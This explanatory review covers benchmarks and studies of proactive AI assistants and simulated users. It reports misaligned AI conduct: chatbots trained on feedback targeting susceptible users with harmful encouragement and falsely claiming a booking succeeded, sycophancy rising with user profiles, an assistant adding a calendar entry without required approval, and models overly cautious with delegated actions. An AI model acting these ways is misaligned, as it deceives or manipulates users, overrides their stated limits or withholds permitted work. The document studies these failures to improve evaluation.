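Nathani and colleagues built the Proactive Agent Research Environment (PARE), a simulated phone with nine main apps, including email, calendar, messages and shopping. A language model plays the phone's owner and can do only what the current screen allows. To send a message, it has to open the messaging app, find the conversation and open it before writing. The assistant has direct access to the same data and needs only two commands to send the message. The user's extra steps give the assistant evidence about what the user wants. For example, a user who opens the calendar and looks at Thursday reveals a goal before acting on it.

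The user and the assistant take turns, starting with the user. The assistant begins in an observing mode, in which it sees the user's actions and can read data from every app but can't change anything. It ends each turn by waiting or by sending the user a proposal. The user can accept the proposal, reject it or carry on with something else. The assistant switches to an executing mode, in which it can change data in all the apps, only if the user accepts. In one scenario, a user who is looking for a flat receives an email that sets a monthly budget. The assistant checks the user's saved flats, finds several that are over budget and offers to remove them.

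Nathani and colleagues use two main measures:

$$R_{\text{accept}}=\frac{\text{accepted proposals}}{\text{all proposals}},\qquad R_{\text{succeed}}=\frac{\text{user's goals achieved by the end}}{\text{all the user's goals}}.$$

For the second measure, a program inspects the final state of the apps, so a polite but useless assistant can't earn points. The benchmark has 143 scenarios, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked. Each lasts at most ten turns. The results for five of the seven assistants, all since superseded by newer models, were:

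| Assistant | Success | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | User gathered context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 74.7% |

Users accepted nearly two thirds of the small Qwen model's proposals, but it achieved the goal in fewer than one scenario in five. It often guessed correctly what the user wanted but failed to do it. Acceptance rates alone would have made it look almost as good as Gemini. Even the best assistants were unreliable. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts in 60.8% of the scenarios, but succeeded in all four in only 18.2%.

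### Proposals that came too early

The last column of the table counts proposals that the user set aside to look for more information before accepting or rejecting them. The typical cause is a half-read email, like Karim's. Nathani and colleagues treat a high rate of such responses as a sign that the assistant intervenes too early.

Users' later decisions support this reading for Claude but less so for Gemma. After gathering context, users accepted 29.8% of Claude's proposals and rejected 4.6%. They accepted nearly nine in ten of the proposals they decided on, so Claude's proposals were mostly good and only the timing was wrong. With Gemma, users accepted 10.1% and rejected 10.4%. Many of its proposals were apparently poor as well as early, so waiting would not have fixed them. Both comparisons are uncertain because the ten-turn limit ended the scenario before users decided on about two thirds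 of Claude's proposals and four fifths of Gemma's.

The column is still more informative than a count of refusals because it distinguishes a user who doesn't know enough yet from one who doesn't want the help, at least when the user visibly goes to read something. An assistant on a real phone could watch for the same behaviour.

### One strict user

Every scenario in PARE has the same kind of user. The language model that plays the user is instructed, in capital letters, to be extremely strict about accepting proposals and to reject any it is unsure about. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out fatigue, mood and multitasking. It also leaves out differences between users in trust and preferred timing, which they see as an open problem for theory of mind. Only the user's goal changes between scenarios, so an assistant couldn't gain anything in PARE by learning who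 its user is.

The simulated user's character varies with the language model that plays it, though nobody designed it to. The researchers repeated 50 scenarios with three models in the user's role, all with the same instructions. Users accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals when GPT-5-mini played them, 80.0% when Qwen did, and 49.5% when another copy of Claude did. For GPT-5's proposals, the figures were 70.7%, 77.0% and 34.7%. The choice of model for the user changed the acceptance rate more than most differences between the assistants did.

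The assistants' ranking by success changed with the model that played the user, although Nathani and colleagues conclude that the ranking stays the same. Gemini 3 Flash came third of four with GPT-5-mini as the user, at 35.0% against Claude's 45.5%, and first with Qwen as the user, at 44.5% against Claude's 36.5%. The paper's conclusion is nearly true of acceptance, where Claude always came first.

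### Same office, different habits

*KnowU-Bench* also uses a simulated Android phone, but with four users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each has a written profile of preferences, habits and constraints, which only the simulated user sees. The assistant has to work out the person's habits from a log of their past actions, with times and places.

In 64 of the tasks, the assistant receives no instruction, only the time, the place and the state of the phone. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, it can order coffee, ask whether to order it, or do nothing. Chen and colleagues run each situation with all four users, so an assistant that treats them all alike will be wrong about some of them. If the user declines, the assistant must drop the matter.

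Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eleven models overall, handled 84.4% of the easy tasks without instructions and 53.1% of the hard ones. In 60% of its failures it stepped in when it should not have, and in 20% it did nothing when it should have helped. These percentages work out to only 12 and 4 cases, so they are at most weak evidence that the model tends to do too much.

Other models failed in the opposite direction, by acting too rarely. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence but acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Claude. Their overall success rates on these tasks were still similar, at about 63% for Qwen and 69% for Claude, so a company can't tell from the overall rate alone whether its assistant will annoy people or neglect them.

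The users in *KnowU-Bench*, such as the grandmother and the developer, differ in what they do and like. The test is not designed to vary how much they trust the assistant or how much they mind interruptions.

### A rating every two and a half minutes

*ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, includes timing preferences in its design. Each of its 32 personas has a different combination of high and low levels of five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, as well as an age, an occupation, interests and daily plans. A language model acts out the persona's day at home. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant sees what the persona is doing and either makes a suggestion or stays silent.

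A second language model then judges this choice from the persona's point of view. It gives one point for each of four criteria:

- the content suits the person's preferences;
- suggestions come neither too often nor too rarely;
- the moment is right;
- the tone is suitable and the suggestion respects privacy and safety.

The judge works from a description written for each persona. One persona, an interior designer, wants about two suggestions every two to three hours, preferably in the late morning or during creative breaks in the afternoon, and none during breakfast or while journaling in the evening. Kim and colleagues surveyed 353 people online to choose the criteria. They dropped a separate criterion about not disturbing concentration because fewer than half of respondents considered it necessary, so interruptions now count only under timing and frequency.

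At each step, the assistant, ProPerAssistant, produces two candidate responses, one of which may be silence, and the judge scores both. Each night the researchers train the assistant on 200 randomly chosen pairs from all the days so far. They use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model to make the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely than the lower-scoring one. The procedure needs a simulated user, because a real user such as Karim experiences either the proposal or the silence and can't rate both.

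Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4, and the share of suggestions that scored at least 3 rose from 51% to 72%. At first the assistant made a suggestion at every opportunity, or about 24 an hour. By the end it made about six an hour. Kim and colleagues call this rate more realistic and user-friendly, but it is still several times what the interior designer wants.

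The assistant adapted much better to some personas than to others. Its highest final score, close to 3.8, was for a persona who liked simple creative prompts and was receptive at regular times. Its lowest, about 2.5, was for one who wanted demanding content, with analytical material between 6 and 9 a.m. and reflective material after 9 p.m. Karim's preferred times depend on the subject in the same way.

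Three graduate students examined a sample of the judge's ratings and found 90.5% of them reasonable. They checked whether each rating suited the persona, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real person of that description would have given the same rating.

### Counting instead of retraining

*Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same personas in a stricter test. A language model read each persona's timing and frequency preferences and marked the exact moments that were right for a suggestion. It marked 1,814 of 160,632 moments (1.1%), or about four a day.

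The researchers then ran ProPerAssistant with a much smaller language model than the original. It found 28.8% of the right moments, but only 1.36% of its suggestions came at one of them. Randomly timed suggestions would have achieved about 1.1%. By calculation, it made nearly 90 suggestions a day. Counting a suggestion as correct if it came within five minutes of a marked moment barely improved the results.

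The result conflicts less with the good scores in *ProPerSim* than it seems to. Kim and colleagues' judge decided whether a given moment was acceptable, and many moments in a free afternoon may be. Wang and colleagues labelled only a few such moments as correct and counted the rest as mistakes, including some that the person might not have minded. But the labels still show that the assistant had learned little about when to speak.

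Wang and colleagues' own method needs no retraining. It divides the day into half-hours and notes how long the current activity has lasted. For each combination, it counts how often the moment turned out to be right or wrong. Since most combinations have few observations, it blends these counts with the person's overall rate, which it weights like 2.5 observations. If $n$ of $m$ moments in a combination were right and the overall rate is $p$, the estimate is

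$$\frac{n+2.5\,p}{m+2.5}.$$

If the overall rate is 1%, the method estimates 29%, not 100%, after one right moment out of one, and 80% after ten out of ten. It makes a similar estimate from activities that resemble the current one, then combines the two, giving more weight to estimates based on more observations. It makes a suggestion if the result exceeds a threshold that it adjusts for each person.

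This simple bookkeeping found 41.1% of the right moments, and 24.9% of its suggestions came at a right moment. It made about seven suggestions a day. Its F1 score was 30.5 out of 100, compared with 2.6 for ProPerAssistant and 1.1 for a version that used only the person's overall rate. Time of day and the progress of the activity accounted for most of the gain, since a version that used only those two scored 25.8. Most of the learning took place in the first four days.

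The comparison favours counting in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues tell the assistant after every decision whether the moment was right, even when it stayed silent. This gives it about 360 answers a day, far more than a real user would provide. With a random quarter of the answers, still about 90 a day, the score fell to 13.4. Second, the moments that a language model marks may follow a more regular pattern than people's real wishes, as simulated requests for help did in *ProAgentBench*, and a table of half-hours can capture regular patterns.

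### Three ways to delegate

The assistant in *ProPerSim* only makes suggestions. A more capable assistant also has to choose how far to intervene. Oh and colleagues test how well assistants choose between preparing, suggesting and executing for different people.

The Proactivity-Gym test (September 2026) has ten scenarios in areas such as research, travel, shopping and finance, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario runs with three user personas. The Reviewer wants to approve changes beforehand, the Planner lets the assistant prepare things within the task, and the Operator delegates certain actions completely.

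In the shopping scenario, Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor really costs £150. A good assistant notices that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday morning. What the assistant may do next differs for the Reviewer, the Planner and the Operator. For the Reviewer, it must ask before saving the purchase plan to Jordan's files. For the Planner, it may save the plan but not buy. For the Operator, it may place the £160 order. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes free on the phone, but reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so there is time for only one. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait, so the assistant should deal with the purchase and set a later time for the warranty.

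Fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves a request, based on the persona, earlier decisions, the time and the user's current level of trust. A language model only puts the decision into words. This avoids a problem in PARE, where swapping the language model made the simulated user stricter.

Oh and colleagues score three things separately. Capability, from 0 to 100, measures whether the assistant recognised what the user needed and did the work well. Timing is the share of runs in which it dealt with the urgent task and explicitly put off the competing one. For trust, they report how often the assistant chose the depth that the persona wanted, along with a rating from 1 to 5 by two language models. The averages for four of the nine models, across the software frameworks in which they ran, were:

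| Model | Capability | Timing | Preferred depth | Judged trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

The timing score is demanding. An assistant that handles the purchase but never mentions the warranty fails, even if it meant to return to it. Claude Opus 5 chose the right task to do first in 73% or 84% of runs, depending on the framework, but said that it was postponing the other in only 44% or 65%. The score also doesn't measure users' timing preferences, such as Karim's preference for hearing about the monitor after lunch.

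The smallest model chose the preferred depth in 42% of tasks and the best in 52%, although the best was three times as capable. One reason for the small gap is that nearly all the models were cautious with every user, treating the Operator much like the Reviewer. When the user had delegated the action, the models made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. In *KnowU-Bench*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by doing too much. It had to infer from users' habits whether they wanted help, whereas users in Proactivity-Gym had stated what they allowed. This difference may not fully explain the contrast, because the models and tasks also differed.

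The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these comparisons. When they set it to the highest level for GPT-5.6 Sol in one framework, the model's capability score rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and its timing score from 10% to 17%, but it hardly improved at choosing depth, meaning how much of the work the user wanted done.

### Judges that overlook a breach

Two language models judged trust after reading the persona and the interaction so far. They rated how understandable, competent and reliable the assistant seemed, whether the user would like it, and whether the user would have faith in it in new situations. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it chose the wrong depth in almost half of its tasks.

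Across all runs, judged trust correlated with capability at 0.70, but with choosing the preferred depth at only 0.23. The judges gave high trust scores to an assistant that did good work even if it had ignored how the user wanted it done. The two judges agreed closely (correlation 0.89), so adding a second judge did not expose the problem.

Developers can use such ratings to train assistants as well as to compare them. Training on these judges' ratings would give an assistant little incentive to ask Karim before writing to his calendar, as long as the entry was correct.

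### Thirty people who read about an assistant

Oh and colleagues also ran a study with 30 people, mostly students and all familiar with language models. The participants read 14 scenarios and imagined being the user, but did not use the agents themselves.

Four of the scenarios were logs of a simulated week. In one, a user who is taking a language class tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The session is correct and doesn't clash with anything. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7.

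Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes went against them, and rose by 1.27 when an assistant that had gone against them returned to respecting them. In the logs with a single breach in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the assistant's last action as entirely appropriate (4.71). In Steyvers and Mayer's model, by contrast, engagement falls and recovers at the same rate. The results are closer to those of Xu's study, where many supervisors lost trust in a failing robot faster than they regained it.

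Participants minded unauthorised actions more than unnecessary questions. In another set of questions, they chose between an assistant with complete work at the wrong depth and one with slightly incomplete work at the right depth. They chose the incomplete but obedient assistant in 68.3% of cases when the user had asked to approve changes, but in only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. Otherwise, in the delegated cases, they accepted an unnecessary question to get the better work. In Horvitz's rule, an unauthorised action therefore has a higher *L* than an unwanted question. The caution of the models in Proactivity-Gym wastes the Operator's time, but it is a less serious fault than acting without permission would be.

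These answers don't prove that people judge trust better than language models do. Participants read logs in which the work was always correct, so they could react only to the breach. The language models rated runs in which the quality of the work varied widely, and people reading the same runs might also have given most weight to quality. A fair comparison would give people and models the same logs.

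### Imperfect work in the morning

Participants in the study said they would have accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 24 of 90 answers (26.7%). They said they would have accepted help that was prepared overnight but still needed correction in 88 of 90 (97.8%).

Much of the gap comes from the scenarios. In one, the user is finishing a job application before a deadline and has 10 points of AI use left for the day, 8 of which the application needs. The assistant offers to write up the user's work history for the next application, which would use 6. A user who accepted would have to finish the urgent application largely by hand, so refusing is common sense. When the assistant offers to do the work overnight instead, accepting does no harm because the work uses the next day's allowance.

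In a milder comparison, immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and would not endanger the deadline or any resources, yet 64.4% still preferred to have the work done overnight. The others chose immediate help, one of them explaining that they wanted to be able to correct the assistant if it went in the wrong direction. A single rule about timing would therefore have been wrong for about a third of the answers, even in this small and fairly uniform group.

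Participants also only read about the interruptions, which is easier than experiencing them. They had no train of thought to lose, no deadline to meet and no flawed draft to correct at seven in the morning. They were also judging on behalf of a user whose wishes the scenario spelled out. Their preference for the obedient assistant was about as strong when they personally would have wanted something else, which suggests that they were reacting to a broken instruction. People may be more or less forgiving of an assistant that has to guess what its user wants and guesses wrong.

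### Which differences the tests include

The four tests make different things vary from one user to the next:

| Test | Simulated users | What differs between users | What the test does not vary by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | one strict user | only the goal, which comes with the scenario | trust, timing preference, preferred depth |
| *KnowU-Bench* | four roles | habits, tastes and routines | trust |
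| *ProPerSim* | 32 personas | interests, preferred times and frequency, tone | trust, preferred depth |
| Proactivity-Gym | three personas per scenario | preferred depth | timing preference |

Trust is the least developed of these. In Proactivity-Gym it changes during a run, but the personas are defined by what they delegate rather than by how readily they trust. Kraus and colleagues' older simulator gives players different levels of readiness to trust, and the user profiles in the ToM-SWE benchmark vary in coding preferences and communication style. Neither the older simulator nor ToM-SWE gives its users preferred hours.

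None of these tests includes both Ruth and Karim, so an assistant could do well on all of them without being able to tell distrust from bad timing. In some, the simulated users also reveal the answer. The personas in Wang and colleagues' study report whether the timing was right, and the users in Proactivity-Gym state what they want to approve. Real users usually refuse without giving a reason. A harder test would include one persona who always distrusts the assistant and another who trusts it but is busy in the mornings, give both the same emails, and let them answer only yes or no. Researchers could write those two personas in an afternoon, but they would still have to find out whether real people behave like either of them.

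## Checking a model of one person against that person

The most direct way to check a model of Karim is to predict what he will do next. Before each proposal, the assistant records the probability that he will accept it, then compares this with his response. The proposals must be ones the model has not learned from. Its predictions must also be better than those of a model of the average user, or the assistant gains nothing by collecting data about Karim.

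### Five proposals to Karim

Log loss is a common score for such predictions. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to what Karim actually did with proposal $i$, the score over $N$ proposals is

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A lower log loss is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69. In an invented example, the average model gives every proposal a 60% chance of acceptance, while the personal model gives proposals a 20% chance in the morning and a 90% chance in the afternoon.

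| Proposal | Karim | Loss, average model | Loss, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | rejects | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Monday afternoon | accepts | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Tuesday morning | rejects | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday afternoon | accepts | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Wednesday morning | accepts | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The personal model scores better despite its large error on Wednesday. If it had given 1% in the mornings instead of 20%, it would have scored 0.97 and done worse. Both versions predict four of the five responses correctly, so counting correct predictions would miss the difference.

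The result also depends on how good the average model is. Suppose the average user accepts 40% of morning proposals and 80% of afternoon ones, because many people are busy in the morning. An average model that includes this difference scores 0.48 on the same five proposals, so the personal model is only about 0.02 better. Most of what the personal model seemed to capture about Karim would then be true of people in general.

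Five proposals are far too few to rule out chance. Even against the simple average model, the same pattern would have to continue for almost 50 proposals before the advantage reached twice its standard error, a common threshold. At four proposals a day, that would take more than two working weeks.

The probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that Karim accepts about 80% of the proposals to which the model gives 80%. An assistant that uses Horvitz's rule needs calibrated probabilities. If Karim's threshold is 60% and the model gives 70% when the true figure is 50%, the assistant will interrupt him when it shouldn't. But calibration alone is not enough. If he accepts 60% of all proposals, a model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it doesn't distinguish good moments from bad ones.

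Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found that training a model to adapt to each person's own ratings brought only a marginal gain over training one on everyone's ratings together. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one given a description of the person in its instructions, and the two trained models. People preferred both trained models to the other two.

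The study may underestimate how much a personal model can help with timing, because it was about the content of answers and its ratings were two years old. The pooled model could also learn some differences indirectly, since people with different preferences ask about different things. In Fogarty's offices, by contrast, two researchers with the same job differed greatly in how often they were interruptible.

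### Leaving the offer to chance

Log loss scores the model only on proposals the assistant made. If the assistant stops making proposals in the morning because it predicts refusals, it won't detect when Karim starts to want them. A correctly predicted acceptance also doesn't show that the proposal helped, since Karim might have made the calendar entry himself.

A micro-randomised trial addresses both problems. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues describe the design for health apps in *Micro-Randomized Trials*. The researchers first define decision points, moments when help might be useful. At each one, the program decides at random whether to offer help. Whether or not it does, it then measures a result that should follow soon. Because the choice is random, the moments with and without an offer are alike on average in everything else, including the person's mood and workload. Randomising also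 makes offers equally good at both times, which the calculation that separated distrust from a bad moment had to assume.

One example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk and works with a wristband that counts steps. Five times a day, such as at lunch or after dinner, it could suggest a walk or a short break from sitting, adapted to the place, the weather and the time. The plan was to send a suggestion with a probability of 40% each time, or about two a day. Over 42 days, each person would have 210 of these decision points. Users could mark a suggestion with a thumbs up or down, or silence the app for up to 12 hours.

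*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses the data, reports that the app also sent nothing when an offer would be pointless, for instance when its sensors showed that the person was already walking. A trial with Karim could likewise exclude moments when he is on the phone to a client.

The trial took place with 44 adults and counted their steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. The average was 253. Suggestions added the following number of steps:

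| Suggestion | Average over six weeks | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walk | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Break from sitting | no detectable effect | not given |

The average effect of all suggestions narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while the effect of suggesting a walk met it. Both effects shrank over the weeks. At the start, suggestions added nearly five times as many steps as they did on average, so a trial lasting only a few days would have made the app look far more useful than it was. The decline resembles the falling engagement in Steyvers and Mayer's model, but step counts can't show whether people had stopped reading the suggestions or had read them and ignored them.

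Steps can be compared with and without a suggestion, whereas a count of thumbs up would have covered only the moments when the app sent something. But someone who walks at lunch because of the app may skip a walk after dinner, and this would show up only in the day's total, not in a half-hour count.

HeartSteps measured the effect on an average participant, and finding the effect on one person takes much longer. Suppose Karim's assistant follows the same schedule for six weeks and records whether he deals with each matter by the end of the day. If it makes a proposal at 40% of the 210 decision points, it has 84 cases with a proposal and 126 without. If he deals with 60% of the matters with a proposal and 50% of those without, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be chance.

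After a year of five decision points a day, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a trial of this length, HeartSteps II, but not every participant provides enough data for a personal model. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used ten participants from the trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing. Karim's job and habits may also change over a year, so the assistant could end up with a precise estimate that no longer describes him.

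### Where simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users could replace such long trials if they behaved like the people they represent. Several studies have compared the two.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in a well-known test of customer-service agents. They then ran the same agent on the same 165 tasks with 31 user simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

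The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave order numbers and other details at once, while the agent had to ask real customers for them. The simulated customers were also more uniform. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. When something went wrong, simulated customers often tried another approach instead of complaining. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

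Newer models still have this problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when told to play users, revealed much more of their task in the first message than real users did. Most simulators trained to imitate users had too many turns that revealed no part of the task, between 18.6% and 50.5% compared with 6.9% for real users. UserLM-2.0, one of the trained simulators, came closest to the rhythm of real conversations.

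Better instructions may not be enough either. In a small test of 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can make some tasks look harder than they are with real people, and others easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer over five runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of the gap between simulated and real results may be chance, because with only five runs per task, some tasks would have landed in a different group if the runs had been repeated.

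The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that chance can't explain. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated users would therefore know less about how well it serves the second group.

### A user who knows too much

A simulated user can also fail by knowing things that the person wouldn't. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often real and simulated users objected or insisted on their view:

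| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Real people objected more when the chatbot disagreed with them than when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna objected equally often in both cases, because its reaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged false, Luna argued against the belief it was supposed to hold 58.1% of the time, while real users objected 12.2% of the time.

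Simulating Ruth can make the assistant look safer than it is. If the assistant misreads the date of a meeting, the real Ruth accepts the entry without checking. The language model simulating her has the email in its input, so it may detect the error and reject the entry.

The fault varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 objected to 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it distinguished between them about as much as people do, but it objected far too often. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, it argued less often against its own beliefs but still disputed challenges it considered wrong. Huang's results also show that simulated users can be more cooperative than real customers when supplying details but more critical than real people when they spot an error.

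### Karim, or a man of his age and occupation

Kraus and colleagues compared the distributions of simulated and real behaviour in their company game, but this comparison can't detect a simulator that assigns the right behaviour to the wrong people. Suppose half of a company's staff accept 90% of proposals and the other half accept 30%. A simulator in which everyone accepts 60% matches the average but not the distribution. If a simulator instead swaps the behaviour of Ruth, who accepts 90%, and Karim, who accepts 30%, it matches both and is still wrong about Ruth and Karim.

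Simulating the variety of real users' behaviour is already difficult. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that their range of behaviour differed greatly from that of real users. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap.

Imitating individuals is harder still. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o also played each of the 530 participants, based on that person's profile, and judged the same four models. Taken together, the simulated participants ranked the models much as people did, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests that stereotyping may be the reason. It reports, as initial evidence, that simulated people given a full personal record were only slightly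 more accurate about the individual than those given only demographic facts such as age.

Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may make better use of a personal record. A company could test this on Karim by giving the simulator his responses from the first month, then having it respond many times to each proposal from the second. The share of acceptances gives a probability for each proposal, which the company can score against Karim's actual response using the log loss. It should repeat the test with only his age and job, and again with Ruth's record in place of his. If his own record predicts his responses no better than these, the simulator is producing a stereotype rather than modelling Karim.

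### How wrong proposals raise the acceptance rate

Even a perfect prediction of what Karim will accept does not show what is good for him, which is why Nathani and colleagues measured success separately from acceptance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth accepts 95% of all proposals and Karim accepts 60% of good ones. A good entry saves two minutes. A wrong one takes ten minutes to sort out later. The assistant first makes 100 good proposals to each of them, then adds 100 wrong ones for Ruth:

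| Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 good ones | 155 | 77.5% | 310 minutes |
| The same, plus 100 wrong ones for Ruth | 250 | 83.3% | −640 minutes |

The acceptance rate rises by almost six percentage points while the two colleagues lose more than ten hours. If the assistant also stopped helping Karim, the rate would rise to 95%. An assistant trained to maximise acceptance would therefore have a reason to find out who trusts it most and give that person more proposals, right or wrong.

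Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can produce this kind of targeting. They repeatedly trained small language models, now obsolete, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others sensible advice.

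In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot lied less but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed no change after the training, and they showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

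Williams and colleagues built the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Their chatbot needed only enough information to tell one kind of user from another, not an explicit theory of anyone's mind. A detailed user model would provide much more information.

### Profiles and flattery

A user model can also make an assistant flatter its user without training on that user's feedback. Researchers call this sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreeing with the user when the assistant should have corrected or questioned them, so agreeing with Karim when he is right doesn't count.

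One study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each tied to a particular invented person and designed to draw false agreement from the model. Each model answered with and without a one-paragraph profile. The right person's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile hardly changed it, so the models were responding to the profile's content and not just its presence. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a large increase isn't an inevitable result of having the user's profile. The effect was also smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

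Real conversations can have the same effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. Five models then gave personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from these conversations. The profile increased flattering agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found more flattery when they had a user profile or retrieved memories. The models also suggested a narrower range of options and left out some that would have been useful to the user.

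Users may not object to flattery. In PRISM-X, training on people's preferences made models more flattering and more eager to form a relationship with the user, and people rated models higher for both. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for the more agreeable answer in three large collections of human judgements, and that preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

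An assistant that offers help unasked can also flatter by staying silent, for example by not telling Ruth that she has promised a client an impossible date. She would have no proposal to reject, so the omission would not show up in the acceptance rate.

### Rewards and tests that protect Ruth

A company could reward its assistant for results that users endorse later, instead of for immediate acceptance. On Friday, the assistant could show Ruth some of the week's calendar entries next to the emails they came from and ask whether each was right. It wouldn't have to show them all, because if 10% of her entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong entry 88% of the time.

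The delay alone would not be enough. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users rated the chatbot after acting on its harmful advice, and it learned to encourage the harm because the simulated consequences were pleasant. Ruth therefore has to see the evidence as well as the result. A week may also be too short for decisions with slow consequences. The assistant shouldn't choose which entries she reviews, because it could learn to pick the ones it got right.

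Showing users the assistant's model of them would help with checking it, as well as with privacy. Kirk and colleagues found that people favoured methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from chat history or demographics. But Ruth may approve her profile without reading it, as she does with calendar entries. The assistant could ask her about one important assumption at a time, such as whether she checks dates before accepting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when the task calls for a factual correction.

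Tests should include enough users who trust too much, and report their results separately. If 2% of users are like Ruth, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample includes two and the assistant harms both, it can still treat 98% of the sample well. A test with 100 users like Ruth and 100 like Karim would reveal the harm.

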